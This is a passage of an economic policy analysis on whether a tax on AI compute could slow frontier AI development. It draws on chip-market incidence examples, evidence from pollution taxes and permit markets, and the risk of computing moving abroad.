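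If four-fifths of next year's compute were under contracts like this, and developers had an elasticity of 1 for the rest, a 100 percent tax would halve the uncommitted part but reduce the total by only 10 percent. That is an overall elasticity of about 0.15 for the year. The four-fifths share is hypothetical, but the shortage has pushed contracts toward firmer commitments. CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, raised its minimum contract from one year to three, and buyers have started to pay more than 20 percent in advance.

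A tax only on computing used for research would work faster. A developer can't return leased chips, but it can switch them from running experiments to serving customers, and it would stop owing the tax on them as soon as it did.

### Who bears the tax when chips are scarce

A shortage of compute changes who bears the burden of a tax. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size is growing about 3.4-fold a year, while several rough indicators of demand are growing about tenfold. These indicators are weak. One of them, the number of tokens Google processes, covers large and small models in unknown proportions. But the rise in rental prices suggests that buyers wanted more compute than the industry could supply.

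Epoch AI estimates that a large order of chips takes about half a year to arrive, a data center takes one to two years to build, a major upgrade of a chip factory takes about two years, and a new advanced factory takes four to five. A rise or fall in chip prices therefore has little effect on the number of chips on the market within a year.

The chipmaker in the earlier example can sell a million chips this year at $40,000 each. If each chip costs $10,000 to make and the company added a $10,000 tax to its price, buyers would face a price of $50,000 and, with an elasticity of 1, would want only 800,000 chips. The company does better to lower its pre-tax price to $30,000 and sell all million.

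This continues until the margin is gone.

| Tax per chip | Chipmaker receives | Buyer pays | Chips sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $40,000 | $40,000 | 1,000,000 |
| $10,000 | $30,000 | $40,000 | 1,000,000 |
| $30,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 | 1,000,000 |
| $50,000 | $10,000 | $60,000 | 667,000 |
| $70,000 | $10,000 | $80,000 | 500,000 |

A $30,000 tax is three times what the chipmaker receives, but developers still buy as many chips as before. The government needs a tax of $70,000 to halve sales. If the chipmaker had no margin to give up, $40,000 would be enough.

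The table assumes that the chipmaker always sells everything it can make, but Nvidia has enough market power to sell less. To sell one more chip, it has to lower the price slightly on all the others, so the last chip adds less than its $40,000 price to revenue. If demand for Nvidia's chips has an elasticity of 2, because buyers can turn to chips from Google or Amazon, the last chip adds only $20,000. That chip costs $10,000 to produce, so any tax above $10,000 would make it unprofitable, and Nvidia would do better to sell fewer chips at a higher price. In that case, a tax could start to reduce sales well before it used up the $30,000 margin on each chip.

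A chipmaker might also charge less than buyers would pay and let customers queue. If buyers would pay $60,000 for a chip that Nvidia sells at $40,000, a $20,000 tax raises what they pay to $60,000, and they still buy every chip. In this case developers bear the tax, but the amount of compute doesn't fall until the price plus the tax exceeds what the buyers at the end of the queue are willing to pay.

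Over several years the tax would affect supply more. Data center companies would plan fewer buildings if they expected lower rents, and chip factories would expand less if they expected fewer orders. But a chip designer that still profits from every chip has a reason to keep ordering as many as it can sell, so its manufacturers may see no change in demand. A tax that only reduces the designer's profit margin could therefore barely slow the growth of compute.

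A tax on research use alone is harder to shift onto chip owners. How much harder depends on the share of the world's compute that goes to taxed research. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest frontier developers used somewhat less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If they devoted half of that to R&D, their research used about a fifth of the world's AI compute.

If the supply of chips is fixed and demand for every use has an elasticity of 1, a 100 percent tax on the fifth of the world's compute used for research would free chips for other users. Rents would have to fall by 10 percent for those users to take them all. Research compute would fall by 44 percent, compared with 50 percent if rents did not change. If research used half of the world's compute, rents would fall by 25 percent and research compute by only 33 percent. If research used all of it, chip owners would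 absorb the whole tax.

Frontier developers' share of the world's compute has been growing, so a tax on research would gradually lose some of its effect unless the government raised the rate.

### Chip tariffs and export fees

Governments have already put charges on AI chips, though not to slow AI. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold to China, in return for export licenses. Nvidia then reported about $50 million in sales of the H20, its chip covered by the deal, for the quarter that ended in October, down from $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April.

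An elasticity calculated from those numbers would be enormous but meaningless, because the US government had stopped the sales in April by requiring a license, and by the time it allowed them again, the Chinese government was discouraging companies from buying the chip. In December the United States agreed to allow sales of a stronger chip, the H200, in exchange for 25 percent of the revenue. Reuters reported that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s for 2026, about three times as many as Nvidia had in stock. It later reported that Chinese customs officials had been told in January not to let the chips in. The orders suggest that a charge of that size did not deter buyers, but prohibitions by both governments had far more influence on how many chips were sold.

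The US tariff on advanced chips is also a poor test of how AI companies respond to higher compute costs, because it did not affect the chips that American frontier developers use at home. In January 2026 the government set the tariff at 25 percent for a narrow group of chips and exempted those bound for American data centers. It applied mainly to chips that passed through the United States on the way to China, and the government used it to collect its share of the H200 sales.

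### Electricity and memory prices

The price of electricity has risen sharply in places, but electricity is too small a part of the cost of compute for this to show much about how AI companies respond to that cost. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, holds auctions to make sure that enough power plants will be available. In the July 2024 auction, the price for the following year rose from about $29 to $270 per megawatt per day. For a data center that runs around the clock, the increase is about 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. A chip that draws 1.5 kilowatts would cost 1.5 cents more per hour to run, which is less than 1 percent of an hourly rent of $2. Demand from data centers was also one of the main reasons for the increase, which makes it harder to isolate how companies responded to the higher price.

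The rise in memory chip prices is a better comparison with a tax, because it was large and every AI server needs the chips. In the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for two common types were on track to reach about four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than the added cost of the parts. SemiAnalysis reports that some cloud operators responded by delaying or abandoning new clusters. This is direct evidence that higher prices can reduce the amount of compute companies install.

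The operators' pullback is weaker evidence about frontier developers, because most of the large clusters then coming into service were already reserved for them, and the operators that pulled back were deciding whether future rents would cover the cost of a server. Their withdrawal worsened the shortage and helped push up rents on existing chips. Demand was also jumping, with Anthropic's annualized revenue nearly tripling that quarter. Nobody can tell how many of the delayed clusters would have gone ahead in a calmer market, or how much research developers gave up because of the delays.

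Memory sellers raised prices themselves and could sell to phone and computer makers instead, so they did not absorb the increase as the chipmaker in the example absorbs the tax. A tax on AI chips alone gives the seller no such alternative. The rise in memory prices is therefore a better guide to what would happen after a tax had used up the chipmaker's margin. Operators without long-term customers would probably cut back first, while developers with signed leases and willing lenders kept building.

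## What comparable taxes did to pollution

Governments have charged companies for pollution for more than thirty years, and the results are the closest thing to a real test of a compute tax. They show how much companies cut pollution when it costs more, how the payments affect the industry, and how a tax works alongside a legal limit.

### Carbon prices

A carbon price is a government charge for each ton of carbon dioxide emitted, imposed through either a tax or required permits. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations* (Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues, 2024) combined 80 studies of 21 such schemes. The studies estimate what emissions would have been without the price, mostly by comparing places or companies that faced it with similar ones that didn't. On average, the price cut emissions by 10.4 percent. In the 17 schemes with a statistically clear effect,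 the cuts ranged from about 5 to 21 percent. Studies that find an effect are easier to publish, and correcting for this lowers the average to 6.8 percent and the range to 4 to 15 percent.

British Columbia's carbon tax, which began in 2008, cut emissions by 5.4 percent (plausible values run from 1.2 to 9.6 percent), which is near the bottom of the range for comparable taxes. The tax averaged $18 a ton over the years studied, or about 4 cents per liter of gasoline, so a large cut would have been surprising.

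Schemes with higher prices did not cut emissions more. China's pilot schemes cut emissions by 13.1 percent at prices below $8 a ton, while the European Union's permit market cut them by 7.3 percent at $20. The largest cut, 21 percent, came from power plants in the northeastern United States that paid only $3 a ton, but cheap shale gas arrived at about the same time and gave them another reason to burn less coal. The effect of a given price in one country is therefore not a reliable guide to its effect in another, let alone to its effect on AI developers.

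Within a single market, though, higher prices do reduce use. Earlier reviews that Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues cite put the long-run price elasticity of fuel between 0.31 and 0.85. If developers responded to the price of compute as drivers and factories respond to the price of fuel, a 100 percent tax would reduce their compute use by 19 to 45 percent. The 4.4-fold cut in capability research that Dean and Larsen want would require a tax of about 470 percent at the higher elasticity and 11,800 percent at the lower one. Both rates are far above any that economists have observed, and fewer than ten of the carbon studies cover a scheme with an average price above $30 a ton.

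Studies that follow a carbon price for longer tend to find larger cuts in emissions, probably because people need time to replace cars and boilers. Extra time would add less to the effect of a compute tax, because developers would adjust partly by making their methods more efficient.

### The ozone tax and the ban behind it

The American tax on ozone-depleting chemicals was much heavier. These chemicals, mainly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, aerosols and foam, destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to limit them under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and the United States added a tax in 1990.

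The tax on a pound of a chemical was a base rate multiplied by a factor for the damage it does to the ozone layer. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *The United States Experience with Economic Incentives for Protecting the Environment* (2001), the base rate was $1.37 in 1990, $3.35 in 1993 and $5.35 in 1995, and then rose by 45 cents a year. In 1995 a pound of Halon-1301, used in fire extinguishers, was taxed at $53.50, and a pound of the solvent methyl chloroform at about 53 cents. A risk levy on AI could have the same form, but the ozone factors came from atmospheric chemistry, and there is no comparable science for setting factors for AI models.

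ILSR, an American research group, puts the first rate at about twice the price of the product, so buyers paid about three times as much as before. Consumption, weighted by damage, fell 37 percent, from 318,000 metric tons in 1989 to 200,000 in 1990. If the tax caused the whole drop, the price elasticity of demand was about 0.4.

The legal limit in force at the time can't explain the drop. According to a later account by the Clinton White House, the treaty's first schedule only required countries to freeze consumption at its 1986 level from 1989 and halve it by 1998. Hoerner, who studied the tax, concludes that it helped cut production by much more than the treaty required.

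But companies could also see a ban coming. In June 1990 the treaty's members agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in November Congress put a similar deadline into law, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)*. A manufacturer that expected to lose its coolant within ten years had a reason to redesign its refrigerators even without a tax. The government was also promoting recycling and substitutes, and according to EPA's 2001 review, the tax's effect is difficult to isolate.

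The limits also helped create the substitutes by giving companies a reason to develop them. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2021) compared CFC substitutes with molecules that have similar uses but are unrelated to ozone. After the treaty, research and patents on the CFC substitutes increased substantially by comparison. The tax gave buyers a reason to switch to the substitutes sooner.

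The tax probably made the most difference in the first few years, before tighter limits ended production. Developed countries had to cut CFC production by 75 percent by 1994 and, with a few exceptions, end it by 1996. Once the limits made a chemical scarce, the tax mostly took the sellers' extra profit, as in the earlier example of scarce AI chips. Congress partly intended this.

Both policies made smuggling profitable, because developing countries could keep producing CFCs legally for another ten years. Pasfield and Paeffgen (2013), in *How to Enforce a Carbon Tax*, report that in the mid-1990s CFCs were second only to cocaine among illegal goods coming through the port of Miami. EPA checked companies that held import allowances and largely missed those that had none. The customs service knew who was importing CFCs but didn't know about the phase-out. An agency that audited only registered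 AI developers could similarly miss unregistered ones.

For AI, the most useful feature of the ozone tax is that buyers could expect the rate to keep rising. If the chemicals' pre-tax price stayed the same, buyers in 1995 paid almost nine times the 1989 price. That was a steep increase for a tax, but holding the growth of AI compute to twofold a year instead of fourfold would require a 64-fold price increase over six years, assuming an elasticity of 1.

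### Sweden's refunded charge

Since 1992, Sweden has charged large boilers and other combustion plants a high rate for emitting nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs and acidify lakes. The rate was 40 kronor per kilogram until the mid-2000s. The government returns almost all of the money to the same plants, in proportion to the useful energy each one produces, so the charge takes little money out of the industry.

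Suppose the average plant emits 300 kilograms per gigawatt-hour of energy. It pays 12,000 kronor for each gigawatt-hour and gets 12,000 back. A plant that emits 200 kilograms pays 8,000 and still gets 12,000. Money moves from dirtier plants to cleaner ones, and the industry as a whole pays only to reduce and measure its emissions.

Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner (2010), in *Innovation effects of the Swedish NOx charge*, found that nitrogen oxide emissions fell from 407 to 205 kilograms per gigawatt-hour between 1992 and 2007, mostly in the first few years. In a survey of 114 plants, about a third of the early reductions cost little or nothing, because operators who had to measure their emissions continuously found they could lower them by adjusting the burners. The charge may not explain the whole fall, since the study had no comparison group of similar plants exempt from the charge, and Sweden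 had set emission limits for individual plants in 1988. Still, most plants went well below those limits. France introduced a similar charge in 1990, at about 1 percent of the Swedish rate and without continuous monitoring, and it had no measurable effect.

The plants' total emissions hardly changed, however, because their energy output rose by 77 percent. Part of that rise came from the government extending the charge to smaller plants. This kind of refund rewards companies for polluting less per unit of output, but also for producing more.

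A version for frontier AI could charge developers for research compute and return the money to them in proportion to the compute each uses to serve customers. The table shows three invented developers under a charge equal to the full cost of their research compute.

| Developer | Research compute | Customer compute | Charge | Refund | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 billion | $2 billion | $6 billion | $3 billion | Pays $3 billion |
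| B | $3 billion | $4 billion | $3 billion | $6 billion | Receives $3 billion |
| C | $3 billion | $2 billion | $3 billion | $3 billion | Breaks even |

Developers would probably resist this less than an ordinary tax at the same rate, since some of them would gain from it. But the scheme depends on having many small payers. A company that gets a quarter of all refunds also gets back a quarter of what it pays, so an extra dollar of research adds only 75 cents to A's net charges and 50 cents to B's. In Sweden, no owner ever accounted for more than 12 percent of the output.

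The refund also has to be based on something that companies can't cheaply inflate. Swedish plants all produce energy, which a meter can measure. If A ran another $1 billion of customer compute, its share of the refunds would rise from a quarter to a third and it would receive another $1 billion, so it could give the service away and lose nothing. Refunds in proportion to revenue would be harder to exploit, although developers could still inflate their sales by selling to one another.

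Returning the money also weakens the slowdown, because B could spend its $3 billion gain on research. If the charge were based on risk scores instead of compute, a developer would have a reason to keep its safety methods secret, because rivals that copied them would pay less, which would shrink the developer's refund. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner show the same problem in Sweden, where a plant that shares a cleaner technique gives up some of its advantage.

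### What trading saved on sulfur dioxide

The American market in sulfur dioxide permits is the best evidence on how much cheaper a flexible policy can be than a uniform rule. Coal-fired power plants emit the gas, which causes acid rain. A 1990 law capped annual emissions from about 3,200 generating units at 8.95 million tons, roughly half the 1980 level, and phased the cap in from 1995. Each plant received free permits and could sell or save any it didn't need.

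*The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) reports that power plants cut sulfur dioxide emissions by 36 percent between 1990 and 2004 while generating 25 percent more electricity from coal. Almost every plant complied, because monitors measured emissions continuously and the fine was $2,000 for each ton emitted without a permit. Trading cost an estimated 15 to 90 percent less than rules that would have told plants how to cut emissions. The range is wide because the studies compare trading with different rules in different years.

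Permit trading saves money when some companies can cut pollution at a lower cost than others. Suppose two plants must cut 20 tons in total, and it costs one of them $100 a ton and the other $500. If each cuts 10 tons, they spend $6,000 in total. If the cheaper plant makes all the cuts and sells its spare permits to the other, the total cost is $2,000. But if their costs are $290 and $310 a ton, trading lowers the total only from $6,000 to $5,800. Frontier developers' costs are probably similar to each other, as in the second example, so trading compute permits would save them less than trading pollution permits saved power companies.

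The cost was low partly because of luck. Railroad deregulation had made it much cheaper to carry low-sulfur coal from Wyoming and Montana to plants in the East, and many plants complied by switching to it. Officials chose the cap without a credible estimate of what different caps would achieve, and early studies estimated that the benefits would roughly equal the costs. Later estimates put the benefits at $59 billion to $116 billion a year, almost all from lives saved by cleaner air, and the costs at no more than $2 billion. That is encouraging for a government that has to act on AI before it can measure the harm, but a policy based on a guess can also turn out worse than expected.

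Court decisions, and the new regulations that followed, nearly destroyed the market and the value of the permits that companies had saved. Before giving up research to save permits for later, AI developers would want to know whether those permits could lose their value in the same way.

### Where the comparison with compute fails

Cutting a year's carbon emissions by 10 percent prevents roughly 10 percent of the damage they would have done. But if the worst harm from AI comes from a single model, having 10 percent less compute only delays the developer that builds it.

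The pollution taxes also worked because companies could give customers the same product while doing less harm. A refrigerator with a different coolant keeps food just as cold, and a power station can burn cleaner coal. The closest substitute for research compute is a more efficient training method, which would let a developer pay less tax and still build the same dangerous model.

The largest difference is the rate of growth. American coal power grew by a quarter in 14 years, while frontier developers' compute has been growing about fourfold every year. The table shows how long the same percentage cut in research compute would delay developers whose compute grows at that rate, if algorithmic progress also depends on compute.

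| Policy | Measured cut | Equivalent AI delay |
|---|---|---|
| British Columbia's carbon tax | 5.4% | 15 days |
| Average carbon price | 10.4% | 29 days |
| Sulfur dioxide permits, 1990–2004 | 36% | 4 months |
| Ozone tax and limits, first year | 37% | 4 months |
| Sweden's charge, per unit of energy, 1992–2007 | 50% | 6 months |

Only the carbon figures are based on a comparison with an estimate of what would have happened without the policy. The others are changes over time that include the effects of other laws and cheaper alternatives, so they probably overstate the policies' effects. Most of the cuts also took years. Swedish plants took about three years to cut their emissions per unit of energy by 40 percent, and AI developers' growth over that time would far more than offset a cut of the same size.

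Delaying AI by a year would require a 75 percent cut in compute. A lasting slowdown in which compute only doubled each year would require developers to use 50 percent less than they otherwise would after one year, 88 percent less after three and 97 percent less after five. Of these four cases, only the ozone policy achieved cuts that deep, and it did so by banning production.

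## Whether a tax would push computing abroad

A country that taxes compute may push computing abroad. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, published by the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that a US tax would send investment to places such as Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates and do little to slow AI worldwide. *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment* (Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson, 2026) makes a similar complaint about two proposals from US senators that would raise taxes on data centers in the United States but not abroad.

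### Four kinds of leakage

A developer can build its next data center in a country without the tax. If the foreign site costs the same and opens just as soon, the developer trains the same models on the same schedule, and the only effect is that the taxing government loses revenue. AI progress worldwide slows only to the extent that the foreign site opens later or costs more.

A developer can also keep its buildings and rent chips abroad, which takes weeks instead of years. World progress again stays about the same, although the developer has to outbid the chips' current users, and rents rise as other developers do the same. A tax on research alone makes this easier, because a company with data centers in two countries can run its experiments abroad and serve foreign customers from home. Current tax rules do little to discourage renting abroad. *No Need to Reboot* (Plowgian, Pepper and colleagues,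 2026) explains that a company that only buys hosting from a foreign data center usually has no taxable presence in that country.

The whole company could move abroad. Its research would slow while staff, contracts and investors followed, and then return to its old pace. The country it left would lose the tax revenue and most of its power to inspect the company.

Or the developer may stay, pay the tax and slow down, while untaxed foreign rivals keep going. World progress then slows only until the best rival catches up, so the delay can't be longer than that rival's lag unless the tax slows the rival too. Suppose a tax delays every American developer by six months. If the best untaxed rival is eight months behind, the world's most advanced model arrives six months late. If the rival is only four months behind, the rival builds that model first, and it arrives four months late.

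### The tax rate at which moving pays

Whether it is profitable to build abroad depends mostly on how soon the data center can open. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models the value of a 100-megawatt AI data center in ten countries over a 12-year life. In the United States it is worth about $10 billion. Opening a year late costs the owner $543 million, and doubling the price of electricity costs $441 million. Differences in land and labor costs matter less, because most of the capital goes into chips and servers, which cost about the same everywhere.

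Epoch AI puts the yearly cost of owning and running a large US data center at $8.5 million per megawatt, with the cost of the chips spread over their working life. That comes to $850 million for 100 megawatts, so a 10 percent compute tax would cost the owner $85 million a year. If the owner discounts future payments at 10 percent a year, 12 years of tax are equivalent to 6.8 years' tax paid at once, or $579 million. Moving pays when the tax saved is worth more than the value lost by moving, which gives

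break-even tax rate = value lost by moving / (yearly cost of compute × 6.8)

If the foreign site's only drawback is that it opens a year later, the break-even rate is 543 / (850 × 6.8), or about 9 percent. The table applies the formula to other cases. The last column assumes the owner expects the government to repeal the tax after the data center's first four years.

| Foreign site | Value lost by moving | Break-even rate, 12-year tax | Break-even rate, 4-year tax |
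|---|---|---|---|
| UAE, after a short war with Iran | $170 million | 3% | 6% |
| Opens a year later | $543 million | 9% | 20% |
| UAE, after a long war | $780 million | 13% | 29% |
| A year later, power at twice the US price | $984 million | 17% | 37% |
| 18 months later, power at twice the US price | $1.3 billion | 23% | 49% |

The 18-month delay is roughly the gap between Germany, where a project takes about 42 months from approval to first operation, and the United States, where it takes about 24. South Korea takes about 40 months, but most countries in the model take between two and three years. In the model, a one-year delay to the US project would put it behind Finland, India and Canada, so a tax of about 9 percent would do the same.

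These rates depend on several assumptions. Epoch AI's estimate of the yearly cost ranges from $7 million to $13 million per megawatt, depending on how long the chips last, so the 9 percent figure could be anywhere from 6 to 11 percent. If the owner can deduct the tax from profits taxed at the US federal rate of 21 percent, the break-even rate rises to about 12 percent. A tax on rental income would drive companies out at a lower rate, because Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the data center to earn nearly $200 million a month at first, almost three times its cost. A developer in a close race would lose more from a delay than in the model, so it would accept a higher tax to avoid one.

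The model also leaves out some reasons to stay. With the war left out, it implies that companies should prefer the UAE even without a tax, because a data center there is worth 3.5 percent more than one in the United States. Yet companies still build mostly in the United States. GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* finds that total costs in the two countries are similar, though its estimates are provisional and exclude the time it takes to connect to the grid. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* adds that foreign sites carry security risks that ordinary business decisions don't account for. The US government can also refuse to license chip exports.

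Avoiding Sebastian Mallaby's 5 percent tax would be worth about $290 million if the tax applied to the data center's full cost for 12 years. That is less than the $353 million cost of a six-month delay, so a foreign site would be attractive only if it opened almost as quickly as a domestic one. Avoiding a 100 percent tax would be worth $5.8 billion, more than ten times the cost of a year's delay. Any tax heavy enough to slow frontier development noticeably would therefore make building abroad worthwhile, unless the developer would still owe the tax there.

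### How much computing could leave, and how soon

An existing data center is harder to move than a planned one. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that a gigawatt of server capacity costs $44 billion, including $30 billion for computing hardware. The owner could ship the hardware, but not the buildings, power systems and land that make up the other $14 billion. Most owners would probably wait until the chips were due for replacement and install the new ones abroad.

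Power is also scarce in many of the places companies might move to. New data centers can wait up to ten years for a grid connection in the Netherlands, five to seven in Britain and up to seven in Germany, according to figures collected by Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Owners can generate their own electricity with gas turbines while they wait, but one of the largest turbine manufacturers has sold all it can make through 2028. The break-even rates above are for a single data center. If many companies moved at once, they would lengthen one another's delays, and the tax would have to be much higher to make moving worthwhile for the last of them.

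Renting computing abroad faces a similar limit. In 2025, about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States and 14 percent were in China, leaving about 11 percent everywhere else. The five largest frontier developers probably use about a fifth of the world's AI compute for research. Every cluster outside the two countries combined could handle only about half of that work.

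The limit will loosen as other countries build more capacity. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* counts almost 24 gigawatts of announced projects in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil. It projects that countries outside the United States, China and Europe will have around 11 percent of the world's AI compute by the end of the decade. It doesn't account for a US tax, which would give developers a reason to fill those sites sooner. So leakage would probably be modest in the first year or two and then grow.

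### How companies have responded to local taxes

American states have competed for data centers for years by exempting their equipment from sales tax, and auditors have tried to measure how many data centers would have gone elsewhere without the exemption. In *Tax Incentive Evaluation*, Justice and Shepherd (2025) estimate that 70 percent of data center construction in Georgia since 2022 would have happened without it. They used state records on 34 data centers that had claimed or applied for the exemption, a national database, and a statistical model that accounts for competing exemptions in neighboring states.

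Georgia's state and local sales taxes total roughly 7.5 percent. If charging them on equipment would drive away 30 percent of construction, the elasticity is about 5, far above the values of 0.5 and 1 that seem plausible for developers' total use of compute. The gap makes sense because a company can build in Tennessee instead and lose almost nothing. Moving abroad costs more, so the elasticity for a national tax should be lower.

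An earlier study of the same exemption assumed that it was responsible for 90 percent of construction. Justice and Shepherd trace that assumption to a 2019 review by JLARC, the audit commission of Virginia's legislature. The official summary of that review, *Data Center and Manufacturing Incentives* (2019), says only that Virginia's exemption has a sizable influence on where companies build. JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) reports that about 90 percent of the industry uses the exemption, but companies will claim a tax break whether or not they needed it.

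Data center companies told JLARC that without the exemption they would build only what was absolutely necessary in Virginia and shift the rest to other markets. They have an interest in saying so, but companies have sometimes acted on such threats, at least briefly. Raw Story's *How a tax break for data centers snowballed* reports that Yahoo and Microsoft halted expansions in Washington State after officials ruled that they didn't qualify for a tax deferral, and that Yahoo told lawmakers it might move to Oregon. There is less evidence about moves between countries. ITPro's *UK firms ponder offshoring AI workloads as energy costs surge* reports that 20 percent of British companies in a survey had moved some AI work abroad because of energy costs, but the company behind the survey, CUDO Compute, sells computing.

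Data centers are easier to relocate than most facilities of their size because they need few people. JLARC heard that a typical building has about 50 full-time workers once it is running. The researchers who use the chips can stay where they are.

### Bitcoin miners and Chinese developers

Bitcoin miners, who run specialized computers to earn new coins, have shown how fast computing can move. When China banned mining in mid-2021, the Bitcoin network's worldwide computing power fell by about half within two months. It had recovered by the end of the year, as miners shipped their machines abroad and some in China kept mining in secret. Kazakhstan's share of the network rose from 8 percent in April to 18 percent in August, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance.

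Kazakhstan then began to tax the miners. From January 2022 they paid an extra 1 tenge (about 0.2 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, and from 2023 the rate ranged from 1 to 25 tenge, with the highest rates on the cheapest power. The country's share of the network had already fallen to 13 percent by January 2022. But that winter Kazakhstan was so short of electricity that its grid operator cut miners off, so the small first tax can't explain much of the fall.

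AI developers would respond less than miners to a tax like this. At 25 tenge (about 5 cents) per kilowatt-hour, the tax could double a miner's power bill, and power is a miner's main running cost. It would add about 8 cents an hour to the cost of an AI chip that draws 1.5 kilowatts and rents for $2 an hour. Mining machines are also easier to move because they work independently, while chips that train a large model need fast connections and elaborate cooling. The miners took half a year to recover, and a large relocation of computing probably can't happen much faster than that.

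Chinese AI developers are a closer comparison, since they have trained models abroad without relocating their staff. American export rules keep them from buying the best chips but have generally let them rent the same chips in other countries. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on rented servers. The Financial Times later reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asian data centers. These cases show that developers can move training abroad, but not how high a tax would have to be to make them do so, because the companies were avoiding a ban.

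### What carbon prices did to heavy industry

Economists measure carbon leakage as the rise in emissions abroad divided by the cut in emissions at home. Branger and Quirion (2014), in *Would Border Carbon Adjustments Prevent Carbon Leakage and Heavy Industry Competitiveness Losses?*, combined the results of 25 modeling studies and found an average leakage rate of 14 percent, or 14 tons of added emissions abroad for every 100 tons cut at home.

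Studies of what companies actually did have mostly found less relocation. *Searching for Carbon Leaks in Multinational Companies* (Dechezleprêtre et al., 2022) looked at where multinationals produced their emissions between 2007 and 2014 and found no sign that Europe's carbon permit market had pushed emissions out of Europe.

This is only mildly reassuring about a compute tax. European permits were cheap in those years, and the industries most likely to leave received most of theirs free. Even a high carbon price adds little to most companies' costs, whereas a tax meant to delay AI by several months might double the cost of research compute. AI developers could also move more easily than steelmakers, who are tied to their plants for decades, because they replace most of their equipment every few years.

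### Ways to make the tax follow the computing

A government could tax a developer on all the compute it uses, wherever the chips are. A US company with $4 billion of research compute at home and $6 billion abroad would owe tax on the full $10 billion, so building or renting abroad would not lower its tax. The United States already taxes some of its companies' foreign profits similarly. Auditors would need access to records from foreign data centers, including those owned by landlords with no obligations to the US government. The developer could also avoid the tax by hiring a foreign research firm and licensing its results, unless the law counted that firm's compute too.

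A worldwide tax gives developers a stronger reason to move the company itself. US law makes this hard to do on paper. Since 2004, it has generally treated a company that moves its legal address abroad as American if its old shareholders still own at least 80 percent of it. But the law can't stop researchers from leaving to start a new company abroad, and a worldwide tax doesn't affect foreign rivals.

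A tax collected from chipmakers would affect almost every AI developer. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that the supply of advanced chips depends on a few companies, such as the designer Nvidia, the manufacturer TSMC in Taiwan and the Dutch toolmaker ASML. A charge on each chip at the point of sale would raise its price by the same amount in Texas and Abu Dhabi, so a developer couldn't avoid it by moving, and foreign developers who buy the same chips would pay it too.

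A charge on new chips would miss those already in data centers and fall on every use of the new ones, not just research. The government could refund the charge for hours that auditors confirm a chip spent serving customers, but it would then need auditors in every country where companies claimed refunds. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which could rule out a charge on chips that American factories sell abroad, so the countries where the companies operate would have to cooperate. The charge would also make Chinese chips more competitive. That matters little now, because China made only 1 to 4 percent as much AI computing power as the United States in 2025, but it would matter more if the charge lasted.

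A tax on access to models would apply where the customers are. Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax of this kind, which foreign and domestic developers would pay on the same terms. But like any tax on sales, it would not cover developers' experiments. Countries that taxed access to American models might also face retaliation. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on digital services the day before the first payments were due, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

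A border charge would apply only to models whose developers had not paid a similar tax at home. The obvious template is the European Union's carbon border charge, which has covered imports since January 2026. An importer of steel, cement or certain other goods pays the European permit price for the carbon emitted in making them, minus any carbon price the producer has already paid. If the producer doesn't supply verified emissions figures, officials use default values. In the studies that Branger and Quirion reviewed, border charges reduced average carbon leakage from 14 percent to 6 percent.

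An import charge is harder to set for AI models than for steel, because emissions rise with each ton of steel produced, while a developer's research compute doesn't depend on how many customers it has. Suppose American developers pay a 50 percent tax on research compute, and a foreign developer uses $10 billion of it and makes 40 percent of its sales in the United States. A charge in proportion to those sales would be $2 billion, only a 20 percent tax on its research compute. Charging the full $5 billion might make the developer leave the American market and continue all its research without paying. Officials would also have to estimate how much compute a Chinese company had used without access to its records. If the company published its model for anyone to download, there would be no importer to charge.

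Governments could instead agree on a minimum rate, as about 140 countries and territories did for corporate tax in 2021. Under that agreement, if a large company pays 9 percent on its profits in a low-tax country, its home country can collect another 6 points to bring the total to 15 percent. If the home country doesn't, other countries where the company operates can. With a 50 percent minimum on research compute, a developer that paid 10 percent in the UAE would owe another 40 percent at home, and no country could attract developers by undercutting the rest.

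The corporate tax agreement took more than two years to come into force anywhere, and frontier developers' compute grows about 16-fold in two years. In January 2026 the participating countries agreed to exempt companies with American parents from the agreement's main top-up taxes. The same rule in a compute agreement would exempt most frontier developers. But a compute agreement would need far fewer countries. The United States and China together host almost nine-tenths of the advanced clusters, so a deal between the two would cover most of the world's capacity from the start.

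### If China does not slow down

No remedy that a government can apply alone would do much about Chinese developers who train on Chinese chips and sell outside the taxing country. The American lead in AI comes largely from having more compute, and a compute tax would reduce that advantage. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Chinese researchers have been very inventive with far less computing power. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months. A 100 percent tax would delay US developers by about six months if their price elasticity is 1, which could erase that lead.

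China would be well placed to take advantage of this. It generates almost two and a half times as much electricity as the United States and can override local opposition to new data centers. A Chinese company that took the lead would win customers, whose payments would help fund its next model, so American companies might not regain the lead even if the United States repealed the tax. The lead also has military value, which tax revenue can't replace.

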